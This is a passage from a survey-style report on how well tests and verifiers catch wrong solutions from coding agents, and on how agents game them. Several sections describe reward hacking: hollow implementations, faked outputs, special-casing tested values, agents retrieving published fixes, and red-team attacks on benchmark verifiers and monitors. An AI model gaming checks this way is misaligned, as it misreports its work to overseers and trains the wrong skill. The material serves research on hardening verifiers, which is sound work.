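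He and colleagues found the same pattern with real solutions. The share of the 7-billion-parameter model's accepted solutions that were correct fell from 95% at the lowest difficulty level to 56% at the highest. For GPT-4o, which produces more correct solutions, the share fell from 99% to 82%.

In reinforcement learning, wrong passes matter most on tasks that the model can't solve at all. Such a task should have no effect on training, because every attempt should fail. But with a false acceptance rate of 1.3% and independent errors, there is a 12% chance that at least one of ten attempts passes. If only one passes, its advantage is +3, about twice that of each passing attempt when three out of ten pass, so the model would learn strongly from a wrong solution. Since AutoCode's errors cluster, this should happen often on a few problems with weak tests and rarely on the others.

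### Why repository tests are harder to write

A contest program has one input channel and one output channel, and the problem statement defines the right answer. A repository repair can change the code in many places, and the issue often doesn't specify all of the expected behavior.

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the database Redis, where a command failed because a number arrived in scientific notation. One correct patch changes the code that formats numbers for scripts, and another changes a number-conversion library in a different part of the project. A test that runs a script and checks the stored value accepts both patches, but a test that requires a call to a particular function would reject one of them.

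To measure how well agents write such tests, Lu and colleagues collected 619 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and the DeepSWE benchmark. They had many models attempt the tasks and removed near-duplicate patches. This left an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task, or 82,579 in total. A patch counted as correct if it passed its benchmark's official tests.

Twelve agents then wrote a set of tests for each issue. Lu and colleagues ran each set on the faulty code, on the gold patch and on all the other patches. Under the strictest measure, a set of tests counts only if it fails on the faulty code, accepts the gold patch and every other correct patch, and rejects every incorrect one.

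| Model | Fails on the faulty code and accepts the gold patch | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Every verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.0% | 82.5% | 49.4% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.21% on the strictest measure, the highest of the 12 agents, but its lead over the two Claude models in the table could be due to chance. Its tests rejected the most incorrect patches, partly because they tended to reject patches whether or not they were correct. This was clearest on the DeepSWE tasks, where they rejected 97% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 34% of the correct ones.

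Even completely broken tests can have a high rejection rate. *VerifierBench* (2026) evaluated verifiers written by 19 model configurations and found that some reject every attempt. These verifiers never accept a wrong solution, but they are useless for training.

The 9.21% is not directly comparable with AutoCode's 98.7%, because AutoCode's figure counts single verdicts, while the strictest measure in SWEPatchTest requires about 133 correct verdicts in a row. A closer comparison is the 85.6% of contest problems on which AutoCode got all 33 verdicts right. The gap is still very large, and it also appears in single verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests failed to accept about half of the correct patches, compared with 1.2% for AutoCode.

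Several things besides the test writers' skill contribute to this gap:

- AutoCode gets its expected outputs from a reference solution. The agents in SWEPatchTest had to infer the right behavior from the issue.
- Lu and colleagues removed tasks whose bugs a panel of test-writing agents could consistently reproduce, so the remaining tasks are harder than average.
- If a test run crashed or timed out, it counted as neither accepting nor rejecting the patch.
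- The official tests can themselves be too strict or too weak, though Lu and colleagues filtered out tasks where a model or a reviewer found such faults.

An unclear issue can affect how a model-written test is scored, as an example from the web server Caddy shows. Caddy failed to start when a setting called `default_bind` listed more than one address. GPT-5.6 Sol's test failed on the faulty code and accepted the gold patch. But it did not check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a patch labeled incorrect. It also required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch labeled correct. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting. Rejecting the correct patch was clearly the model's mistake, but the patch labeled incorrect may have been a reasonable reading of the issue.

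### What a check against the gold patch misses

Training pipelines can discard tests that reject the gold patch, as R2E-Gym and similar systems do, but this check misses many faulty tests. In SWEPatchTest, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests accepted the gold patch on 367 tasks, but all their verdicts were correct on only 57 of those (16%). A model that sees the gold patch while writing the tests might describe the right behavior more accurately, but it might also be more likely to write tests that reject other valid solutions.

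Lu and colleagues also ran candidate tests on many patches to choose examples for training a test writer. They fine-tuned copies of a 30-billion-parameter model on repair trajectories, with or without examples of test writing. The copy trained without these examples got every verdict right on 1.3% of the tasks. Adding examples chosen by the gold-patch check raised this to 2.3%, and adding the same number chosen by their verdicts on many patches raised it to 3.2%. The last two results differ by only six tasks, but using many patches also led to better rates of acceptance and rejection.

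### Errors that human tests miss

Even when model-written tests are too unreliable to use alone, adding them to an existing suite can expose wrong patches that pass the human-written tests.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for two subsets of SWE-bench. Two of the researchers examined each case where a patch had passed the original tests but behaved differently from the gold patch. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests. In one, from the plotting library seaborn, a function had to handle missing data in either of two columns. The original test covered only gaps in both columns, so a patch that crashed when just one column had gaps still passed.

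*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later found many more errors by looking for them more deliberately. It first had GPT-5 write tests that run the lines affected by the gold patch. GPT-5 then wrote plausible but wrong versions of the patch that still passed, and added tests to reject them. The final tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, all from the 30 leading agents. The rejected patches were on half of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

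Some of the new tests were too strict because they depended on details of the gold patch. The pipeline twice had a model loosen such tests, but a manual inspection still found them in 53 of the 500 tasks, and the researchers corrected these by hand. With those 53 tasks left out, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches, about 15% of the total, so the main finding does not depend on the corrections.

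Some rejected patches may not be wrong. In one task, Django had to pass a database password to another program. The gold patch converts the password to text first, and a new test with a numeric password rejected 25 patches that skip this step. Those patches would crash on a numeric password, but the issue, as the paper summarizes it, does not mention them.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a similar result for the same benchmark. An auditor wrote tests that the gold patch passes and the agent's patch fails, and these tests overturned 26.8% of the patches that had passed. The figure probably includes some patches that differ from the gold patch in a way the issue allows.

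Both sets of results fit the pattern in SWEPatchTest. Models are good at writing tests that reject wrong patches, but people still have to remove the tests that reject correct patches.

### Executed tests and model judges

Instead of writing tests, a model can read each attempt and judge whether it is correct. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares the two methods using the same models on short Python problems. The models judged attempts fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.87 on one set of 378 problems. (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect judge would score 1.) The verifiers they wrote did badly, rejecting 58% to 92% of correct attempts.

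Most of those false rejections were avoidable. Keeping only the verifiers that accepted known-correct solutions reduced the false rejection rate to at most 5%, but left fewer problems with a usable verifier. An unchecked verifier is riskier than an unchecked judge because a mistake in a verifier affects every attempt at its problem, while a judge makes a new decision each time. For the same reason, checking a verifier once can prevent many wrong verdicts.

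Judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting correct ones, and for hard tasks that is the more harmful mistake. In *SLMJury* (2026), wrong answers accepted as correct made up 60% to 65% of the mistakes by the three best small judge models. Those models had at most about 14 billion parameters and judged mainly mathematics and general reasoning, so the figure may not apply to large models that review code.

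Agreement between several model judges is also weak evidence that they are right. When Zhou and colleagues had models and experts rate the quality of invented contest problems, GPT-4o's and o3's ratings correlated at 0.72. o3's ratings correlated with the experts' at only 0.07, although the experts agreed with each other about as well as the two models did. Rating quality is more subjective than judging correctness, but models could also share mistakes when judging correctness.

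Tests and judges work best together, as they did in Jain and colleagues' experiment with R2E-Gym. A judge can detect an unmet requirement that no test covers.

Rubrics, such as the written criteria in sudo L7, make a judge's decision more specific, but someone still has to interpret each criterion. The engineers in sudo L7 sometimes disagreed with each other, so it is hard to measure a model judge's accuracy beyond the engineers' own level of agreement.

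Unlike tests or rubrics, formal specifications state the required behavior precisely enough for a computer to check a proof that the code meets it. In *SWE-Proof*, agents wrote their own specifications before repairing the code. The auditor's new tests lowered the average pass rate by 27.0 points when the specifications were in structured English, but by only 0.1 points when they were formal.

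## Whether agents can earn the reward without doing the task

To test how easily agents can cheat a verifier, researchers tell a model to pass it without doing the task. In one large audit of terminal tasks, models managed this on about one task in six, in both a human-written set and a model-written one. Rates for repair tasks vary much more, because they depend heavily on which model makes the attempt and what counts as an exploit.

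### Comparing a passing patch with the reference

Rajan attacked 49 harvested tasks from SWE-bench Verified, all from the astronomy library Astropy or the web framework Django. Besides the issue, the attacking model could read the fail-to-pass tests and the gold patch's first 30 lines, with an instruction not to copy them. It proposed up to three patches per task, and Rajan ran those the model was confident about.

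A patch that passes isn't necessarily an exploit, since the attacker may have solved the task after all. Rajan therefore compared each passing patch with the gold patch in two steps:

1. A program compares the changed lines, ignoring spacing and comments, and discards any patch that matches.
2. A model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks the ones that the issue describes. The script runs twice on the gold patch, to drop inputs with unstable results, and once on each remaining patch.

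A task counts as exploitable if at least one passing patch gives a different result from the gold patch. For example, if a patch to `parse_duration` worked only for the exact text in the test, the script would reveal this by running the patch on "2h15m".

| Attacker | Exploitable tasks | Exploitable, counting only cases that the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (mean of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
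| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the gold patch (mean of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Without the comparison, the first figure would have been 28.6%, because on three tasks Claude Sonnet 4 had passed only with the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 submitted the correct fix more often when it couldn't see the gold patch, and 28 of its 91 passing patches matched that patch. The correct fix is often the shortest way to pass, though the model may also have remembered some of these public fixes.

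The tests were the same in all three rows, so the rate depends on the attacker as much as on the tests. It also depends on how strictly one judges differences from the gold patch. A patch can differ from it and still be a valid alternative, especially on inputs that the issue doesn't cover. Rajan read the patches by Claude Sonnet 4 and found clear exploits on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%).

The last row is probably closest to reinforcement learning, where the agent doesn't see the gold patch. But the attacker still saw the fail-to-pass tests, which SWE-bench hides from agents and SWE-smith leaves in the repository.

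Comparing synthesized and human-built tasks requires having the same model attack both. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits on two of 16 usable R2E-Gym tasks, and possibly on two more whose stored records were too incomplete to tell. This is consistent with its rate on SWE-bench Verified, but a sample of 16 tasks could reveal only a very large difference.

Weak tests might also raise the scores of models that aren't trying to cheat. Across 134 published sets of results, models' pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had exploited than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. But the gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points, for all the tasks Claude Sonnet 5.5 had passed by any means, so the main reason for it is that these tasks are easier to pass.

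### Wrong fixes that earned the reward

Rajan also examined passing attempts from three public training sets, in which the agents had not been told to cheat. Rajan again ran each patch beside the reference solution, and models then judged whether the differences made the patch wrong.

| | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym | Open-SWE-Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the problem | A model or program broke working code | People's code changes | People's pull requests |
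| Attempts checked | 873 | 485 | 384 |
| Different result on a case that the issue describes | 19.4% | 16.7% | – |
| Judged to be a wrong fix | 6.9% | 5.4% | 2.3% |

The wrong fixes ranged from incomplete repairs to clear exploits. One patch left a registry loading only 400 of its 589 components. Another special-cased the exact value the test checked. Many of the other differences were harmless, such as the order of a list.

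The gap between SWE-smith and R2E-Gym could be due to chance. The lower figure for Open-SWE-Traces, a set from NVIDIA based on harvested tasks, is harder to interpret because Rajan checked it differently. A patch in that set counted as wrong only if two models and a stricter final review agreed. The rate would be 4.4% if eight unreviewed cases were also wrong. For SWE-smith, the rate is 6.4% if two separate model reviews must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labeled any of these cases.

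A later check of the rest of SWE-smith's trajectories used nearly the same procedure as the check of Open-SWE-Traces, which allows a fairer comparison. It found 264 more wrong fixes among roughly 4,100 trajectories, or about 6%, so stricter judging doesn't seem to explain the gap. But SWE-smith's trajectories include several attempts at some tasks, so one weak test can count more than once. They are also more than a year older, and weaker agents make more mistakes that the tests can miss. The evidence suggests that the harvested set has fewer wrong rewards, but it doesn't show that harvesting is the reason.

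Even if SWE-smith's rate is really higher, the gaps are in the projects' own tests, not in model-written ones.

Two of the nine wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces passed because the tests check only unrelated work from the same pull request. On these tasks, an agent can ignore the issue and still earn the reward. Tasks made by inserting a bug into working code rarely have this fault, because the bug has to make the tests fail. SWE-smith has a different problem with its model-written issues, which the agent's patch followed more closely than the reference solution did in 15 of the harmless cases.

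### Repairing the tests with a model

Developers can try to close these gaps by having a model write more tests. When Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the exploits, 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (61.9%) failed on the gold patch, so they would have rejected a correct solution. The causes Rajan looked into were simple, such as importing a module from the wrong place or asserting the opposite of a function's documented behavior.

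Running each new test on the gold patch removes these errors but does not catch tests that accept both the gold patch and the exploit. A model judge was unreliable at finding such tests. It labeled a test as blocking an exploit 92 times, and of the 61 labels that could be checked by execution, only 31 were correct. In one run, it labeled seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired when only one was.

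Rajan's later procedure accepts a test only if the reference solution passes it and the wrong patch fails it. It produced tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes found in SWE-smith's trajectories. Each test blocks the patch it was written for, but it may still reject correct solutions that differ from the reference, which was a common fault in the model-written tests that Lu and colleagues examined.

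### Attacks on newer benchmarks

Careful human work reduces exploits, but the size of the reduction varies widely. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack four benchmarks from 2026, once seeing only what the agent would see and once with the tests visible. Rajan counted an attack only if the reference solution passed an extra check that the attacking solution failed.

| Benchmark | Exploitable tasks |
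|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 23 of 100 |
| DeepSWE benchmark | 9 of 112 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 2 of 62 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 1 of 67 |

For another 35 of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks, the checks could not determine whether a passing patch did the task, so the benchmark's rate may be much higher. The engineers who repaired this benchmark wrote almost no new tests, so most gaps in the inherited tests remained. The hand-written DeepSWE verifiers did better. On the two terminal benchmarks, attacks worked only when the model had read the verifier.

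A verifier can resist attacks and still accept wrong results. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where agents produce scientific results, an agent with up to an hour per task failed to cheat on any of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then took correct results for 40 tasks and damaged them in known ways, for instance by scaling the numbers. Five of the 40 verifiers accepted clearly wrong results, although none of the one-shot attacks had exploited those five.

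Agents that aren't told to cheat exploit these tests much less often than the attack rates might suggest. Rajan confirmed that 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) from leading models on the DeepSWE benchmark were wrong. This is a strict lower bound, because Rajan counted a patch only if it produced a different result on a stated requirement and received three unfavorable verdicts from models. TestJack, another audit that Rajan cites, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark, though it used a different rule and examined different models and attempts. The size of the disagreement shows that these measurements are unsettled.

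### Human-written and synthesized terminal tasks

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) used the same three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to attack terminal tasks from several sources. The models made more than 40,000 attempts to pass the verifiers of 1,860 tasks without doing the tasks. Another model judged whether the passing attempts had cheated. The researchers then attacked 395 candidate tasks again and confirmed 331 as exploitable, with some manual checks.

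| Set | Tasks | Confirmed exploitable |
|---|---|---|
| SETA | 1,376 | 17.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 15.7% |
| Original Terminal-Bench | 233 | 15.5% |
| Terminal-Bench Pro | 200 | 24.0% |
| OpenThoughts-TB-dev | 70 | 12.9% |

(Some sets overlap. Terminal-Bench 2.0 shares 88 tasks with the original.)

SETA, the synthesized set, started from about 1,300 question-and-answer pairs that people had written about using a computer (Shen, Rainton and colleagues, *SETA*). One Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent turned each pair into a specification, and a second wrote the environment, solution and tests. *Terminal Wrench* used a version from January 2026. A larger release, made with Claude Opus 4.6, followed in July (Shen, Huang and colleagues, *SETA*, 2026).

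People wrote the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its exploit rate is less than two points below SETA's, and with so few tasks the difference could easily be chance. Under this attack, SETA's model-written verifiers were about as easy to exploit as Terminal-Bench's human-written ones. The attack doesn't measure how many correct solutions each set rejects.

Terminal-Bench Pro, an Alibaba benchmark that *Let It Flow* (2025) uses as a harder test of terminal agents, has the highest rate, at 24.0%. Bercovich and colleagues do not state who wrote its tasks, so this rate is not evidence for or against either human-written or model-written tasks.

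About 62% of the confirmed exploits were hollow implementations, which pass the tests without containing any real logic. The next largest group, at 29%, faked the expected output. (An exploit can belong to several groups.) SETA's execution checks can't detect such weaknesses because they run each task's tests only on the untouched environment and the reference solution, and a hollow implementation is neither.

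### Why a later paper reports 53%

Members of the same team later published very different figures for how many of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 are exploitable. *Terminal Wrench* lists 14. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, June 2026) reports 13, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) reports 47, or 53%.

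The increase must come from a change in how tasks were counted, not from stronger attackers, because all three papers list the same three attacking models and the same total of 3,632 successful exploits. Zeng and colleagues count every task with at least one exploit that a model judge confirmed, while *Terminal Wrench* required a second round of attacks. This looser rule doesn't fully account for the new figures, because the October total of 409 exploitable tasks exceeds even the 395 candidates that entered the second round. Zeng and colleagues give no reason for the change.

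The count of exploitable tasks in SETA was 238 in both the June and October papers, while the count for the Terminal-Bench family doubled from 85 to 171. The two counts may no longer follow the same rule, so the comparison in *Terminal Wrench* is safer than one between the Terminal-Bench family's new 53% and SETA's 17%, which would make human-written tasks look three times as exploitable.

### Answers left within reach

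Synthesized tasks leak their answers differently from harvested ones, because a pipeline that removes working code can leave traces of it in the environment. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, trained its Composer 2.5 model partly on tasks in which an agent deletes a feature from a project while keeping the rest working, and the model has to rebuild it. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model became increasingly good at finding these traces. In one case it worked out a deleted function's inputs from a leftover cache, and in another it reconstructed an interface from compiled code. Cursor found these cases with monitoring agents but does not report how common they were.

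The answer to a harvested task is already published. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain at Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had looked up the fix instead of working it out. Most of these agents found it on the public web, and some in the project's stored history.

Jain then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The score of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by less than one point, so agents seem to have become better at finding answers or more likely to look for them.

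Claude Opus 4.8's score fell much less than the 63% might suggest. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of its 87 points, but it lost only 14, so it could apparently solve around three-quarters of those tasks without the published answer. Some of the 14 points may also reflect the loss of legitimate help, such as online documentation. Even so, rewarding an agent for looking up the fix trains the wrong skill.

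To keep agents from finding the solution, developers can erase a project's history and restrict network access. Self-play SWE-RL also restores the original test files before grading. Blocking the web doesn't remove traces inside the environment, which depend on how each project was built and what tools have run there. A bug newly added to public code has no published fix, but the correct code may still be online.

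### Hardening a verifier against attack

Zhong and colleagues used three agents to repair exploitable verifiers automatically. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer changes the verifier to block it, and a solver checks that an honest attempt still passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out. The hacker can read the verifier, which helps a weak model find flaws that a stronger model might find without reading it.

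On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, this cut a stronger attacker's success rate from 39.2% to 16.7%. It also cut the pass rate of legitimate attempts from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, a new check rejected a reasonable improvement to the method because it compared the agent's calculations with those of the reference.

In another experiment, Zhong and colleagues left out the solver and checked each change to the verifier only against the reference solution. They used KernelBench, where agents speed up programs for graphics chips. The final verifier stopped the attacks they tested, but it also rejected every legitimate attempt because it blocked the standard way of submitting a program. The checks missed this fault because the reference solution didn't use that method. After a model relaxed the faulty restrictions, 98% of one solver's legitimate attempts passed and the attacks still failed.

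Zeng and colleagues improved the approach by moving grading to a separate container that receives only the files the task asks for, so the agent can't tamper with the verifier's software. They also made each change pass three checks: a model reviews it, known legitimate solutions must still pass, and a new solver must succeed without help. The hardening model was GPT-5.6 Luna for the terminal tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra for KernelBench. The table shows the results when a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, attempted the tasks.

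| Share of attempts that pass | Terminal-Bench (102 tasks) | SETA (155 tasks) | KernelBench (53 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, before | 93.1% | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Legitimate, after | 91.2% | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| Attack, before | 69.9% | 90.1% | 93.1% |
| Attack, separate grading only | 30.1% | 62.8% | 3.1% |
| Attack, after | 12.1% | 35.1% | 0.0% |
| Attack with the verifier visible, after | 63.1% | 74.2% | 81.1% |

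Hardening blocked most attacks by an agent that can't see the verifier, and caused few legitimate solutions to fail. Without checks on each change, only 71.2% of legitimate attempts on Terminal-Bench passed at the end of hardening. In one task, a change accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a new one that needed an extra file, and the fixer then corrected the change.

The synthesized SETA tasks remained easier to exploit than the human-written ones. More legitimate solutions to them also stopped passing, and the pass rate with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the solver fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. The two samples are not equivalent, because the researchers chose SETA tasks already known to be exploitable and the attack rate on them was higher from the start. The results could therefore reflect this difference in samples, or they could mean that model-written verifiers are harder to repair.

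Hardening cost about $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task and $1.65 per SETA task in recorded model use, though these figures leave out some model calls. That is far less than the cost of the two hours that engineers spent on each flagged task in SWE-Bench Pro. However, hardening requires a task that a weaker model can already solve.

Attackers that could read the hardened verifier still succeeded in most attempts. This matters less if the verifier stays secret, but an agent in training can learn about it through the rewards. Monitoring can also catch exploits, and it works best when agents explain what they are doing. Bercovich and colleagues tested a monitor at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts. It caught 82% of exploits when it saw the full record and 44% when it saw only the agent's actions and their results.

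Some tasks cannot be fixed by improving the verifier. Zhong and colleagues describe one that asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the container, the result looks exactly like an ordinary deletion.

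## What training results say about task quality

Synthesized tasks can be about as useful for training as harvested ones, judged by how much agents improve. Training results are much weaker evidence of whether the tasks are sound, because many other things affect the score and agents can learn a lot from faulty tasks.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison changes only the tasks. The base model, teacher, agent software, number of trajectories, amount of computing and test set must stay the same, because any of them can affect the results more than the tasks do. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) raised an untrained 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 8.3% to 37.2% by switching the agent software alone, though the switch made no difference to a larger model.

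*SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also report similar effects.

| What changed | Scores on SWE-bench Verified | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Base model trained on SWE-smith trajectories: Qwen 3 or Qwen 2.5, both with 32 billion parameters | 25.3% or 32.6% | Shen and colleagues |
| Teacher's written reasoning: removed or kept | 23.0% or 41.0% | Shen and colleagues |
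| Length of text the trained model can use at once: 32,000 or 64,000 tokens | 49.5% or 54.2% | Shen and colleagues |
| Project history that contains the fix: hidden or visible during the test | 52.6% or 57.6% | Tao and colleagues |
| End of training: 200 steps after the best score, or at it | 55.6% or 64.2% | Liu and colleagues |

The first row shows that how much a set of tasks helps depends on the model being trained. SWE-smith's trajectories added only about one point to Qwen 3, which scored 24.4% before any training. Qwen 2.5 gained about 25 points, having started near 7% in SWE-smith's own evaluation.

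Small differences can also be due to chance. Shen and colleagues evaluated 78 set-ups three times each and found a median standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs. With that much variation, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about one point, so a gap of less than two points is weak evidence of a real difference.

### SWE-smith at 500 trajectories

Yang and colleagues compared SWE-smith with two earlier datasets, SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym, using the same number of training trajectories from each. For SWE-smith, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt 800 randomly chosen tasks and GPT-4o attempt another 200. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 500 of the passing trajectories, and it scored 28.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The paper reports this as 8.2 points higher than the result for SWE-Gym and 0.7 points higher than the result for R2E-Gym.

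The lead over R2E-Gym is three or four tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance. The lead over SWE-Gym, whose tasks are harvested, is about 40 tasks and probably not chance. (The paper's own results table lists SWE-Gym at 20.6%, which would make the lead 7.6 points.) But the tasks were not the only difference.

The agent software differed too. Yang and colleagues used SWE-agent, while their table lists the SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym models under OpenHands. In the same table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 33.6% with SWE-agent and 53.0% with OpenHands, so the software alone could produce a gap of this size, in either direction. SWE-agent didn't necessarily lower the SWE-smith student's score, because a student adapts to the software it trains with.

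SWE-smith also covers many more projects than SWE-Gym, which alone could raise the score. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a broad synthesized collection can beat a narrow harvested one, but it is weak evidence that each synthesized task is better than a harvested one.

### Synthesized and harvested tasks in reinforcement learning

Comparisons within one paper can avoid most of these problems. R2E-Gym tested both real and model-written issues, and Self-play SWE-RL included a comparison with human data. Kim and colleagues made another comparison, using tasks for which a model also wrote the new tests.

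In one pipeline, a model starts from a real project and writes a description, a reference solution and fail-to-pass tests. The agent in training attempts each task several times, and the pipeline revises or discards tasks that are too easy or too hard for it. For one task, changing only the description raised the solve rate from 0% to 50% and then to 100%.

Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their 4-billion-parameter model on about 300 of these synthesized tasks, and separately on about 300 harvested tasks that were also at the right difficulty for the model. The model's score rose from 39.4% to 49.1% with the synthesized tasks and to 48.0% with the harvested ones. The model trained on synthesized tasks scored 48.2% when they evaluated it again, so the two sets improved the model about equally.

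Four more rounds of about 300 synthesized tasks each brought the score to 61.5%. According to Liu and colleagues, training on harvested tasks with the same recipe reached at most 53.4%, even with 1,500 tasks. But the pipeline also adjusted each round of synthesized tasks to the model's current ability, so the tasks' origin may not explain the whole difference.

Liu and colleagues then reached 62.0% with the same base model on 3,606 unchanged R2E-Gym tasks, using about one-sixth as many training attempts. They changed the training method instead, for example by withholding the reward from badly formatted actions and by reducing numerical mismatches between the programs that generate attempts and the one that updates the model. Their agent software also gave the base model a higher starting score, 47.4%. A better training method can evidently make up for a lack of fresh tasks, so it is risky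 to credit a high score to the tasks.

### Selecting trajectories without tests

Shen and colleagues tried generating training data without running any tests. A teacher model gets a random function and a vague instruction, such as a hint that something about the function is unclear or faulty. It makes a change and then writes a description of it. In a second attempt, the teacher sees only the description and tries to make the same change. The pipeline compares the two patches line by line:

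r = (changed lines that appear in both patches) / (changed lines in the first patch).

If the first patch changed ten lines of `parse_duration` and the second reproduced six of them, r would be 0.6. Shen and colleagues call a trajectory hard-verified if r is 1, soft-verified if it is between 0 and 1, and unverified if it is 0.

The researchers trained student models on up to 7,400 trajectories selected with different minimum values of r, including zero. At each dataset size, the scores were similar, with no statistically significant differences (p = 0.066). The researchers conclude that strict verification brings no benefit at this scale. They suggest that even a wrong attempt teaches a student model how to interpret a request, navigate a project and turn an intention into an edit.

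This is weaker evidence about tests than it appears. Even an r of 1 means only that the second patch reproduced the first, which nobody had checked for correctness. The experiment had no group of trajectories selected by running tests. The p-value is also close to the usual threshold, so a difference of a point or two remains possible.

A separate, more direct comparison used the same base model, the same teacher (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 4,776 trajectories each from SERA and SWE-smith. The student scored 30.0% after training on SERA's hard-verified data and 25.3% after training on SWE-smith's. The two sources differ in their tasks as well as their checks, since SERA's tasks include refactoring and other changes that are not bug fixes. Still, the result shows that data without tests can train a student at least as well as data selected with them. In a similar comparison, SERA's data did about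 as well as the mixture of SWE-smith and R2E-Gym data that Sonwane and colleagues used as their baseline (48.5% for SERA and 49.9% for the mixture).

Tao and colleagues even improved their student model by adding failed trajectories to its training data. Training on 14,100 passing trajectories gave a score of 41.0%, and adding about 4,000 in which the agent found the right file but failed the tests raised it to 42.2%. That is only six more tasks, and the gain may have come just from having more data.

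They gained more, about two points, by not training the student on individual steps that had caused errors. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. A student trained by imitation learns to copy every step, so a correct final patch does not make up for useless or mistaken steps.

Running tests can still help with selecting training data. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) compares terminal trajectories that passed automatically generated checks with ones that GPT-5.1 judged successful without running anything. Student models trained on the trajectories that passed the checks did better at every training set size from 1,000 to 8,000 trajectories.

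### Strengthening the tests in reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues studied verifier quality in reinforcement learning. They first audited 17,861 tasks from three datasets, all of which had passed the usual fail-to-pass check. An agent running Qwen3.8-27B wrote plausible but wrong patches from the task descriptions, along with correct alternatives, and ran the tests on them.

| | SWE-rebench V2 | Scale-SWE | R2E-Gym |
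|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the tests | People | Model | People, or a model where the change had none |
| Tasks audited | 5,308 | 9,038 | 3,515 |
| Tests too loose: a wrong patch passes | 21.8% | 35.5% | 28.1% |
| Tests too strict: a correct patch fails | 23.1% | 18.1% | 8.0% |
| Tests check something other than the request | 12.1% | 2.4% | 0.8% |

The human-written tests in SWE-rebench V2, the dataset from Badertdinov and colleagues, were more often too strict or off target, while the model-written tests in Scale-SWE were more often too loose. The audit found test faults in 57% of the SWE-rebench V2 tasks and 56% of the Scale-SWE tasks. Human-led audits usually find faults in about 30%, so the auditing model may have been too harsh. It also had to judge for itself which patches were wrong.

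Some faults are obvious. In one R2E-Gym task, the agent has to make an image function invert black-and-white images. The test calls the function but doesn't check the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged earns the full reward.

Liu and colleagues then had the same model strengthen the loose tests. It could see the gold patch, but its prompt allowed only checks that followed from the description or from established public behavior. This gave them 4,889 tasks in two versions that differed only in the tests. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each version:

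| | Original tests | Strengthened tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | At most 55.5% through step 350 | 59.1% at step 200 |
| Training tasks solved in all eight attempts by step 250 | 40.9% | 29.0% |

The model trained with the strengthened tests scored higher than the one trained with the original tests at every step compared, although it appeared to master fewer of its training tasks. The other model had probably not mastered some of the tasks it appeared to master.

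This is good evidence that loose tests can hurt reinforcement learning, but most of the paper's comparisons come from a single training run per condition. The experiments also used only tasks with loose tests, so the effect should be smaller in an ordinary dataset. Part of the gain may come from stricter tests making tasks harder. The system stops using a task once the model solves it in all eight attempts, so stricter tests keep more tasks in training for longer.

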